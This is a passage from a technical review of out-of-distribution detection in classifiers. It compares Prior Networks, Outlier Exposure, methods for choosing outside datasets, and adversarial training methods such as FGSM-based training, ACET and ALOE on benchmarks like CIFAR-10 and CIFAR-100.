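The Prior Network's result on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet was only 1.2 points below its result on new images from CIFAR-100, the outside set it was trained on, so what it had learned carried over almost completely to other photographs. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the predictions of one network with different units randomly switched off, did not really improve on the plain network. Its entropy gave 90.6% on SVHN, 90.9% on LSUN and 89.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

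The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Malinin and Gales trained the Prior Network for 100 epochs and the plain network for 45. They also used less dropout for the Prior Network, because the outside images already regularised it.

Results were even better with an easier in-domain set, house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the outside set, the AUROC was at least 99.8% on CIFAR-100, LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, compared with about 94% for a plain network. House numbers look so different from other photographs that CIFAR-10's ten classes of animals and vehicles were enough to represent those other photographs.

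In 2019, Malinin and Gales repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the reverse KL loss, using mutual information as the score. The AUROC was 98.2% on SVHN and 95.7% on both LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. An ensemble of five plain networks, trained without outside data, reached 89.5%, 93.2% and 90.3%.

### The failure on CIFAR-100

The same paper also reports a case in which outside training seems to have done harm. Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network with CIFAR-100 as the in-domain data and Tiny ImageNet as the outside set. It separated CIFAR-100 from LSUN with an AUROC of 100.0%, against the ensemble's 85.6%, and from SVHN with 84.8%, against 78.9%. On CIFAR-10, however, it reached only 57.8%, not far above chance, while the ensemble reached 76.5%.

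Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier and the outside data, not to the loss. They expected a more accurate classifier to better capture what is in-domain, and a more suitable outside dataset to provide a better contrast.

Their error rates give little support to the part about accuracy. The Prior Network misclassified 28.1% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 30.4% for a single plain network and 26.9% for the ensemble. A 1.2-point difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain an 18.7-point difference in AUROC. The paper has no AUROC for a single plain network on this task, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured 75.4% for one with a different architecture, so ordinary training seems to give about 75% without any outside data.

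The part about the outside set is more plausible, though a better set may only prevent the damage. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 classifier with a huge and varied collection of web images as the outside set, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. They also used a different loss, so we can't tell whether the loss or the outside set avoided the drop to 57.8%. Malinin and Gales's results don't rule out the loss as the cause either, because they include no CIFAR-100 network trained with forward KL.

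Image style may be part of the explanation. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny web images, whereas Malinin and Gales had to shrink the Tiny ImageNet pictures to half their width and height. A network can separate CIFAR-100 from Tiny ImageNet partly by traces of this processing, which wouldn't help it separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. When CIFAR-10 is the in-domain data and CIFAR-100 is the outside data, the network can't rely on these traces and has to learn about the objects in the pictures.

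Abbasi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a dustbin class. They trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with shrunken ImageNet photographs as the outside set. It rejected all the LSUN images, which they had also rescaled, but only 23.6% of the house numbers. Neither paper isolates the effect of resizing, so its role remains a hypothesis.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues addressed the problem of choice by using a very large and varied outside set. For SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. These pictures are too coarse for classifiers of larger photographs, so for Tiny ImageNet and the scene collection Places365 they used ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, after removing the thousand classes in the standard version.

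Hendrycks and colleagues also tested three text classifiers, for newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), question types (TREC) and film review sentiment (SST). The outside examples for all three were sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They report the following average AUROCs, in percent, over OOD test sets that they kept separate from the outside training data.

| In-domain data | Outside training set | Plain classifier | With Outlier Exposure |
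|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | WikiText-2 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| TREC | WikiText-2 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| SST | WikiText-2 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The practical gain is clearer at a strict threshold. At a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD inputs, the plain CIFAR-10 classifier also rejected 34.9% of legitimate images, while the exposed one rejected 9.5%. For CIFAR-100, the rate fell from 62.7% to 38.5%, which is still too high for most uses.

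These averages include several easy test sets. Three of the eight sets for CIFAR-100 were random noise or computer-drawn blobs. Over the other five, the average AUROC was 83.5% with Outlier Exposure and 73.1% for the plain classifier.

The gains were smallest where the OOD images came from the same source as the in-domain images and differed only in their classes. Examples are CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and Places365 with 69 scene categories that it leaves out, where the AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set improved more, from 87.9% to 93.3%.

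Tiny ImageNet is an apparent exception. Its AUROC against 800 other ImageNet classes rose from 72.8% to 97.9%, but the outside training set also came from ImageNet, so its examples resembled the OOD test images unusually closely.

Hendrycks and colleagues improved their results further with two changes to the method. First, they trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start, which takes more time and memory than fine-tuning. This reduced the share of legitimate images rejected at the strict threshold from 9.5% to 6.2%, and the classification error from 5.3% to 4.3%. Second, they scored inputs by the outside loss, which depends on all the class probabilities and not just the largest. For Tiny ImageNet, this raised the average AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5%.

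A dustbin class also benefited from Outlier Exposure, but Hendrycks and colleagues found it less competitive than uniform targets.

### Size, variety and style

The outside set can be much smaller than the full 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Because fine-tuning was brief, the experiments often used only around 1% of the collection, or about 800,000 images. Detection was only negligibly worse when the outside set was limited to 50,000 images.

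The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset was withdrawn by its creators in 2020 after other researchers found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. Later experiments often use a filtered subset of 300,000 of its images or a reduced-size version of ImageNet.

Variety has a larger effect, up to a point. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Their test data had one OOD image for every five in-domain ones, so an uninformative score would give an AUPR of about 17%. Ten outside classes gave 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%, and further classes brought almost no improvement. A CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the outside set hardly improved on the plain one, apparently because ten classes of animals and vehicles represent little of what lies outside a hundred classes.

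The plateau at about 30 classes doesn't show that 30 are enough in general, because all the classes in this experiment came from CIFAR-100. Images from a different source might still have improved the results. The same classifier reached an average AUPR of 90.5% with 80 Million Tiny Images.

The outside set does not have to resemble the OOD inputs the classifier will receive. Exposure to web photographs raised the AUPR of an MNIST classifier from 94.2% to 97.0%. For film reviews, replacing Wikipedia articles with books from Project Gutenberg changed the AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%, even though the two kinds of text have quite different statistics.

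Outside data is more useful when it resembles the in-domain data. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by preprocessing the outside text to resemble the in-domain text. They argue that without this step, a network may satisfy the training objective by using easy cues that don't help it detect other OOD inputs. For instance, a text classifier could detect Wikipedia sentences by their punctuation. Reliance on such cues would also explain the pattern in the CIFAR-100 experiments with shrunken photographs.

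### Class overlap

Similarity becomes a problem when outside images show objects from the known classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no labels, but CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks. Malinin and Gales nonetheless state that the two datasets describe different objects, so that their classes don't overlap.

Abbasi and colleagues applied a stricter rule. Before using CIFAR-100 as the outside set for CIFAR-10, they removed its two groups of vehicle classes and its groups of small mammals, medium-sized mammals and large carnivores. When CIFAR-100 was the in-domain data, they kept only the 62 classes of the shrunken ImageNet with the least conceptual overlap. These decisions relied on human judgement, and neither team compared training with and without the doubtful classes.

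A strict rule can also exclude the most useful outside images. Foxes and wolves could best teach a classifier where its dog class ends, but if developers remove them because they look like dogs, only easier examples such as furniture and flowers remain.

### Predicting which outside set will work

Developers could train a classifier with each candidate dataset and compare the results, but this takes a lot of computation. Abbasi and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one plain classifier, trained on the in-domain data. They run each candidate set through it and count how many images it assigns to each known class. Images from a good outside set should be spread evenly over the classes. If nearly all of them land in a few classes, a classifier trained with that set gets almost no outside examples near the other classes.

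By this test, CIFAR-100 is a better outside set for CIFAR-10 than SVHN, because a plain CIFAR-10 network assigned most of SVHN's house numbers to only five of its ten classes. When CIFAR-100 was the in-domain set, the shrunken ImageNet photographs spread more evenly across the classes than LSUN. Abbasi and colleagues then trained dustbin classifiers with all four combinations. The table gives the percentage of each test set that the classifiers rejected.

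| In-domain data | Outside training set | In-domain images | SVHN | LSUN | Shrunken ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.07 | 99.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, overlap removed | 5.7 | 93.4 | 85.7 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.03 | 0 | 100 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet, overlap removed | 0.9 | 23.6 | 100 | 97.4 |

The classifier trained with house numbers as its outside set learned to reject house numbers but almost no other outside images. The one trained with CIFAR-100 rejected most images from every test set, but it also rejected 5.7% of legitimate images. A dustbin class rejects images at a fixed threshold, so part of the difference between the two may come from where that threshold lies. This matters less for the two classifiers of CIFAR-100 images, which both rejected under 1% of legitimate images. The difference between them is also smaller,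 and even the one trained with the better outside set missed most house numbers.

The test's weakness is that an outside set can spread evenly over the classes and still cover only a small part of each. *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets* (Abbasi, Shui and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with three measures, computed from a plain classifier's outputs and the feature vector its penultimate layer produces for each image.

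The softmax-based entropy turns the count of assigned classes into a number. If $p_k$ is the share of outside images that the classifier assigns to class k, it is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

With ten classes, an even spread gives the maximum of 2.30, and an even spread over only five classes gives 1.61.

The coverage ratio measures how much of the in-domain data has outside examples nearby. For each outside image, Abbasi and colleagues find the k nearest in-domain images in feature space and mark them as covered. The ratio is the share of in-domain images covered at least once. The coverage distance is the average distance between an outside image and its k neighbours.

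They look for high entropy and a high coverage ratio, and give less weight to distance. Each measure can reveal a problem that another misses. High coverage with low entropy can mean that the outside set surrounds a few classes thoroughly but leaves the rest exposed. A remote set can also get a high coverage ratio, because every image has nearest neighbours however far away they are, and only the distance would show that the set is remote.

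The coverage ratio also depends on the number of outside images. With k = 1, a set of 10,000 images can cover at most 20% of 50,000 in-domain images, so a fair comparison needs candidate sets of equal size.

In experiments on images and audio, Abbasi and colleagues found that the outside sets that scored best on the measures gave significantly better detection of new OOD data than those that scored worst. The measures are therefore useful for discarding poor candidates, but there is weaker evidence that they can rank several reasonable ones, because this comparison covers only the extremes.

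Abbasi and colleagues also argue against merging all available datasets because this would unbalance the training data and make training take too much computation. Outlier Exposure largely avoids both problems by drawing a limited number of images from a large pool.

### Choosing examples from a large pool

A random sample from a web collection contains many images on which the classifier is already uncertain, and these contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Developers can instead favour the outliers on which the classifier is most confident, so that each training step corrects a larger error.

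Hendrycks and colleagues tried this by giving difficult outliers more weight in the loss. Detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs but became slightly worse on easy ones such as random noise. Evidently, a network can't learn everything it needs to detect easy outliers from hard examples alone.

*POEM* favours outliers near the estimated boundary between in-domain and outside data, but adds some deliberate randomness to the selection. It keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries in feature space. In each round it samples one boundary, selects the outliers closest to it and updates the distribution with the results. While the boundary is uncertain, the samples vary between rounds, so the selected outliers come from different regions. As the distribution narrows, the selection concentrates on one boundary.

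This randomness doesn't guarantee variety within a batch, since the hardest outliers may all be near-copies of each other. *DOS: Diverse Outlier Sampling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Jiang and colleagues, addresses this by clustering the candidate outliers on their features and taking the most informative example from each cluster. Both methods depend on the current network's features, so they can miss differences that the network doesn't yet represent.

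### Pools that contain in-domain images

A pool of web images almost certainly contains pictures of the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed exact CIFAR images from their pool, but this leaves other photographs of cats, ships and trucks.

The ideal output under uniform targets shows how much harm in-domain images in the pool do. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common and clearly distinct classes, the loss weight is 1, and a tenth of the pool is in-domain. If those images have the usual class proportions, the pool's density at every in-domain image is a tenth of the in-domain density. The in-domain share of the training weight there is 1/1.1, or 91%, and the ideal confidence is 92%. Confidence falls by the same small amount for every class, so the ranking of inputs hardly suffers.

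The result is much worse if the whole tenth consists of cats. Cats are then as common in the pool as in the in-domain data, so only 50% of the weight on a cat picture comes from the in-domain data. The ideal confidence falls to 55% for every cat and stays at 100% for the other nine classes. A threshold that rejects many OOD inputs may also reject all the cats. The average contamination is the same in both cases, so developers need to know which classes it affects.

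One remedy is to control the rejection rate with clean data. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called WOODS that does this. Its outside data are the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives, a mixture of in-domain and OOD inputs in unknown proportions. WOODS trains the detector to reject as much of this mixture as possible while rejecting no more than a small, fixed share of the labelled in-domain data and keeping the classification loss below a set level.

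The constraint on rejection works because in-domain inputs in the mixture come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If half the mixture is in-domain and the detector may reject at most 5% of in-domain inputs, it has to accept at least 47.5% of the mixture. Once it has rejected that 5%, it can reject more only by finding inputs that are OOD. This reasoning fails if the in-domain inputs in deployment look different from the labelled ones, for example because they come from a new camera.

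Another remedy is to sort the pool before applying the penalty. Yang and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which also introduces a set of benchmarks called SCOOD. They object that the usual benchmarks count every image from another dataset as OOD, so a CIFAR-10 classifier is expected to accept a dog from CIFAR but reject one from ImageNet. SCOOD labels images by content, so a dog is in-domain whichever dataset it comes from. Existing detectors did considerably worse on SCOOD, which suggests that they had relied on differences between data sources.

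Their training method clusters the labelled images together with an unlabelled pool. If one known class dominates a cluster, the pool images in it are given that class label and join the in-domain data. Only the remaining pool images get the uniform target. This sorting can recover useful training images that a fixed rejection limit would leave unlabelled, but it can also assign wrong labels. For example, a wolf image placed in a cluster of dogs would train the classifier to label the wolf confidently as a dog.

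## Can adversarially altered in-domain inputs serve as outside examples?

Developers can make adversarial examples from the in-domain data, so they don't need to collect an outside dataset. Each known class gets outside examples in proportion to its training images, whereas a real outside dataset may cover only a few classes. The drawback is that all these examples lie close to in-domain images.

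### Following the gradient

Ordinary training changes a network's weights to reduce its loss on an image. An adversarial method leaves the weights alone and changes the image to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(y, x)\big)$$

Here y is the true class, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and the gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. To increase the loss, it raises a pixel value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. A targeted version subtracts the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong class, which makes that class more probable.

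Small adversarial changes to the pixels add up because they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose a logit is a linear function of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. Raising each value by 0.03 where its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.03 where its weight is negative, raises the logit by 4.6. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift it by only about 0.08.

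One step may not be enough, because the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size η and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(y, x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to that limit. Ten steps take about ten times as much computation as FGSM, so Malinin and Gales trained with FGSM and used iterated methods for testing. During training, they generated new altered images for each batch using the network's current weights.

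### The off-manifold argument

Malinin and Gales argued in 2018 that adversarial examples are a special type of OOD input. They assumed that natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A small perturbation probably moves an image off this manifold, and a larger one moves it further away. The altered image then lies outside every distribution of natural images, including the in-domain one.

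The region is plausibly thin, since choosing every pixel value at random almost always produces noise. But photographs contain camera noise and compression errors, which give the region some thickness. A perturbation smaller than this normal variation may not move an image out of the region.

Most directions lead out of a thin region. If natural images occupied a 30-dimensional region of a 3,072-dimensional space, a random perturbation would on average have only about 1% of its squared length along the region. However, an adversarial perturbation follows the network's gradient instead of a random direction, so this calculation doesn't prove that it leaves the region.

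Malinin and Gales recognize that a perturbed image may stay on the manifold of natural images. It is then another natural image that the network misclassifies, for example one that lies where two classes meet. They consider such cases unavoidable because classes overlap. High distributional uncertainty would be wrong for such an image because the image is familiar.

They also use the manifold to explain why attacks are easy. The boundaries between a classifier's known classes extend off the manifold, where no training images shape them. An image may therefore be far from any class boundary along the manifold but very close to a boundary just off it.

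The last step, from "off the manifold" to "OOD", is correct by definition, but it doesn't establish that a classifier should reject the input. Making every CIFAR-10 image slightly brighter also produces a different distribution, yet nobody would want the classifier to reject those images. The usefulness of rejection depends on whether the classifier can still give a reliable answer.

### When the true class stays the same

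If an attack changes a picture of a cat by one brightness level per pixel, the picture still shows a cat. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) use human vision as the standard for such cases. They argue that if a perturbation doesn't change an image's meaning, it is best for the classifier to predict the correct class rather than refuse to answer.

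A flat Dirichlet target trains the network to reject the altered image. Because that image is almost identical to its original, the network can hardly reject one without rejecting the other, and the accepted region becomes narrow. In the one-dimensional example with in-domain data from N(0, 1), if developers make the outside examples by moving in-domain inputs 0.1 to the left or right at random, the outside examples are an equal mixture of N(−0.1, 1) and N(0.1, 1). The system then accepts only inputs between −1 and 1, and rejects 31.7% of in-domain inputs. If the loss weight is above about 1.005, it rejects everything.

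Developers could reset the threshold, as with any other outside set. But between −3 and 3 the two densities differ by less than 5%, so a network would have to learn that difference very precisely to rank inputs correctly.

Real adversarial images don't overlap with the originals this completely. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount, and a network may learn to recognise that regular pattern. It would then avoid rejecting in-domain images, but would learn little about other OOD inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their classifier similarly memorised the noise pattern in its outside examples.

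### Adding adversarial examples to a real dataset

The next table compares the two Prior Networks that Malinin and Gales trained on CIFAR-10 in 2018. One used only CIFAR-100 as its outside set, and the other also used FGSM images, with a perturbation size that varied at random between batches. Both networks had the same architecture and trained for equally long. All figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

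| Measure | CIFAR-100 only | CIFAR-100 and FGSM images |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| AUROC on SVHN | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| AUROC on LSUN | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| AUROC on Tiny ImageNet | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| Peak rate of undetected iterated attacks | about 80 | about 15 |

The last row gives the share of attacks that change the predicted class and leave the uncertainty below the threshold. Malinin and Gales set the threshold where this rate equals the share of unaltered images that the system rejects. At the 15% peak, the system thus rejects 15% of unaltered images, which would be too many for most uses. A rate above 50% means that the altered images tended to get lower uncertainty than the unaltered ones. The network trained with CIFAR-100 alone reached about 80%, and a plain classifier and Monte Carlo dropout both exceeded 90%.

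The improvement against attacks is large, and it held for ten-step attacks in testing although training used single-step examples. On natural OOD images, the improvement is zero for SVHN and 0.5 points for LSUN, which is smaller than the reported spread of 0.6 points for the second network. The network learned to detect perturbations from the altered images, but apparently learned very little about unfamiliar objects.

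Both networks' outside sets included CIFAR-100, so the experiment supports adding adversarial examples to a real dataset, but not replacing the dataset with them. It also does not show whether the accepted region became tighter. The classification error counts wrong answers when the system rejects nothing, so it would stay the same even if the network became uncertain about many legitimate images.

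Malinin and Gales found their Prior Networks hard to attack and took this as evidence for the manifold interpretation. The evidence is weak, because a network that had only learned the typical pattern of a gradient attack would also resist such attacks.

### The right class with low precision

In 2019, Malinin and Gales changed the target for altered images to a Dirichlet with a concentration parameter of 2 for the right class and 1 for every other class, so the network should still predict the right class but with low precision. The value added to the right class's parameter, β, is 1 for an altered image, 100 for an unaltered image and 0 for the flat Dirichlet.

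Under the Bayesian update that Ulmer and colleagues describe, the new target corresponds to a flat prior plus one observation of the right class, while the target for an unaltered image corresponds to a hundred observations. The next table compares the targets for ten classes.

| Target | Right-class probability | Each other class | Precision | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image (β = 100) | 0.92 | 0.01 | 110 | 0.035 |
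| Altered image (β = 1) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 11 | 0.343 |
| Flat (β = 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.374 |

The new target resolves the conflict over the class because the original and altered cat images both have "cat" as their most probable class. The network is no longer trained to stop recognizing a cat when the image is slightly altered. If the system accepts the altered image, its answer is still correct.

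The new target only partly resolves the conflict over uncertainty. Its mutual information is ten times that of the target for an unaltered image and nearly as high as that of the flat target. For very small perturbations, the effective target lies between the targets for the original and altered images. With complete overlap and the loss weight of 30 that Malinin and Gales used, it would have a concentration of about 5.2 for the right class and 1 for each other class. Its mutual information would be 0.27, closer to the altered target's value than to the unaltered target's, so the system could still reject many legitimate images.

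Complete overlap is an extreme case, because most of the perturbations in training were larger. Malinin and Gales drew the perturbation size for each image from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels, on a scale of 256. About half of the images therefore changed by more than 20 levels, and about a fifth by less than 8.

The value of β for altered images sets how the network should treat them. At β = 100, the target is the same as for the original image, as in ordinary adversarial training, which trains the network to classify altered images correctly without extra uncertainty. At β = 0, the network should reject them. The 2019 target is much closer to rejection, but it keeps the correct class slightly ahead of the others.

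The single observation could also help training in evidential networks, a related family of Dirichlet models. These networks output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class and add 1 to get the concentration parameters. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) proves that if such a network gives zero evidence for every class, the gradient of its loss on that example is zero. A flat target for slightly altered images could push the evidence for their originals towards zero, where the network would stop learning from the labels. A target with one unit of evidence avoids that point. Prior Networks don't have this problem, because their concentration parameters are exponentials of the logits and still change with the logits at a value of 1.

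The low-precision target can't fully replace the flat one because it requires the input to have a correct class, and a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier has none. A network that should handle both kinds of input needs the low-precision target for altered images and the flat target for unfamiliar objects.

In 2019, Malinin and Gales adversarially trained some networks with FGSM images as the only outside examples, and trained others with real photographs as the outside set. They report how well the adversarially trained networks resist and detect attacks, but not their AUROC on natural OOD images, so the experiment doesn't show whether altered images can replace a real dataset. The 2019 results on SVHN, LSUN and Tiny ImageNet come from the networks trained with real photographs.

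Malinin and Gales claim that attacks designed to evade detection need far more computation to succeed against these networks than against Monte Carlo dropout or ordinary adversarial training. This doesn't mean that such attacks are impossible, and the advantage was smaller for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that they mostly tested attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and they left several other strong attacks to future work.

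### Later tests of Dirichlet models

Other researchers had also claimed that Dirichlet models resist attacks. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) introduced one that needs no outside examples, and listed resistance to adversarial perturbations as one of its two main improvements.

Kopetzki and colleagues tested that model, a Prior Network and two other Dirichlet models. They used PGD to change the predicted class and then measured whether differential entropy could separate the altered images from the originals. With equal numbers of both, an uninformative score gives an AUPR of about 50%. On CIFAR-10, the Prior Network's AUPR was between 35.4% and 56.0%, depending on the size of the perturbation, and the evidential model's never exceeded 48.4%. In one example, the network classified altered versions of a frog picture as a deer or a bird, with about the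 same precision as for the original or higher.

On CIFAR-10, the Prior Network's lowest score came at the largest perturbation. This is the opposite of what the off-manifold argument implies, which is that larger perturbations should be easier to detect because they take an image further from the natural ones. The altered images may well have left the manifold, but a network trained only on natural photographs doesn't necessarily become uncertain there. This agrees with the 2018 experiment, in which CIFAR-100 alone gave little protection against iterated attacks.

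The results don't directly test the 2019 claim, because this Prior Network used CIFAR-100 as its outside set, not altered images. It was also a weak Prior Network. Even without an attack, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUPR of only 54.4%, while the other three models scored between 80% and 83%. Malinin and Gales had reported an AUROC of 98.2% for the same pair of datasets. AUPR and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but the Prior Network's last place among the four models suggests something went wrong in its training.

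Kopetzki and colleagues then added altered images to the training data of all four models. Ordinary adversarial training made the predicted classes more robust but didn't help any of the models detect attacks. This is expected, because such training teaches a network to treat altered images as normal.

They also tested whether small changes to an image can alter the decision to accept or reject it. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the majority decision. If the majority is large enough, the method guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the outcome. The table gives the Prior Network's results at three noise levels. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the network accepts with such a guarantee, and the second is the percentage of SVHN images that it rejects with one.

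| Examples added in training | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 / 3.7 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Attacks on the predicted class | 99.8 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 31.1 / 60.7 |
| Attacks on the uncertainty | 1.1 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Random noise | 1.5 / 97.5 | 0.8 / 99.4 | 89.3 / 38.7 |

A detector that accepted every image, or rejected every image, would score a total of 100 in each cell. The Prior Network clearly exceeds this in only one of the twelve cells, random noise at the highest level. In most of the others, it either accepts almost every image or rejects almost every image. Robust training therefore tended to change which kind of image the network got wrong, without helping it tell the kinds apart.

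This result is limited because the Prior Network performed no better without robust training, and because the test uses a fixed threshold, which Kopetzki and colleagues chose on validation data. Noise that shifts all the scores past that threshold may cause some of the sudden switches between accepting and rejecting. Another model in the test, which estimates the density of the in-domain data, did benefit from training with random noise. At the lowest noise level, the share of CIFAR-10 images it accepted with a guarantee rose from 23.6% to 63.3%, while the share of SVHN images it rejected fell only from 99.3% to 93.4%.

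*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) trains a Dirichlet network to give an altered image the same concentration parameters as its original, on the principle that harmless changes should not cause rejection. The method therefore treats altered images as in-domain data, and the network should become more uncertain only when a perturbation leads it to a wrong answer.

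Sournac and colleagues compared their method with six forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their main measure of uncertainty is the share of images that the system both misclassifies and accepts, averaged over all acceptance rates, so lower is better. Methods that resisted attacks better did not reliably score better on this measure. For example, one newer method had higher average accuracy on unaltered and attacked images than standard adversarial training (69.90% versus 68.05%), but also a slightly higher share of accepted errors (8.00% versus 7.85%). Their own method reached 71.84% accuracy and 6.52% accepted errors.

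This is evidence that a Dirichlet network can stay confident on harmless alterations and still rank its own mistakes better. But the main tests used attacks and common image corruptions, such as noise and blur, and didn't include images of unfamiliar classes. They don't show whether training a network to accept altered in-domain images also makes it more likely to accept OOD inputs.

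## What is gained by making outside inputs adversarial?

Ordinary training on outside data lowers a classifier's confidence on the outside examples, but its confidence can still be high on inputs very close to them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a chimpanzee and a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure. The classifier has low confidence on the original photograph, but a barely visible change to the pixels makes it overconfident. Several methods therefore start from an outside input, search nearby for the point where the classifier is most confident, and train it to have low confidence there.

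### The objective

The methods add an inner maximum to the second term of the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in-domain}}\big[\ell_{\text{in}}(x,y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outside}}\Big[\max_{\|u-x'\|\le\epsilon} \ell_{\text{out}}(u)\Big]$$

PGD searches for the highest loss within a distance ε of the outside input x′, and training then updates the network's weights to reduce the loss at the point u it finds. When ε = 0, this is ordinary training on outside inputs.

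An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so training the network to reject it conflicts with the in-domain term of the loss, especially when the change is tiny. Altering a picture of a chimpanzee avoids this conflict because the picture still belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the uniform target stays correct however small the change is.

The training target can become wrong if the adversarial search starts too close to the in-domain data. Hein and colleagues note that if the outside and in-domain distributions overlap, the search may end at a genuine in-domain input. This almost never happens with noise, but it can with a pool of web photographs, which contains pictures of the known classes.

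Even an ideal detector performs worse under attack. In the one-dimensional example, with in-domain data from N(0, 1), a detector that accepts 95% of in-domain inputs also accepts 14.9% of inputs from N(3, 1). If an attacker can move each of those inputs 0.5 towards zero, it accepts 29.5%. But changing every pixel by one brightness level barely makes a chimpanzee look more like a dog, so an ideal image detector should perform almost as well under that attack as without it.

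### Starting from noise: ACET

Hein and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 as Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET). They made half of their outside images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by choosing every pixel at random, then smoothed the images and stretched their contrast. The adversarial search took 40 PGD steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness levels. Despite this large limit, the altered noise didn't resemble any in-domain image.

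One experiment compared ACET with training on the same noise without the adversarial search. On CIFAR-10, both methods perfectly separated unaltered noise from in-domain images. When a 200-step attack altered the noise, the AUROC was 99.9% for ACET and 3.2% for training without the search. The classification error was 8.4% for ACET and 8.9% for a plain network, so the robustness did not reduce accuracy.

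ACET also made the network less confident far from the data. In Hein and colleagues' test with scaled-up noise, the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3. When the images were brought back into the valid pixel range, the share with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For house numbers, the share was still 50.2% with ACET.

### Perturbing both sides: ALOE

An attacker can also make a detector reject legitimate inputs. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of attack together, raising the confidence on OOD images and lowering it on in-domain ones. The attacks could change each pixel by at most one brightness level. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure, the AUROC fell from 98.5% to 25.1%. For a classifier of German traffic signs, it fell only from 99.9% to 96.1%.

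The ALOE training method perturbs the images in both training sets by up to one brightness level. The in-domain images keep their correct labels, and the outside images, from 80 Million Tiny Images, get the uniform target. This raised the AUROC under attack to 91.3% on CIFAR-10. Classification accuracy on unaltered images was 93.9%, compared with 94.1% for a plain network. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain images, ALOE still accepted 54.0% of the attacked OOD images.

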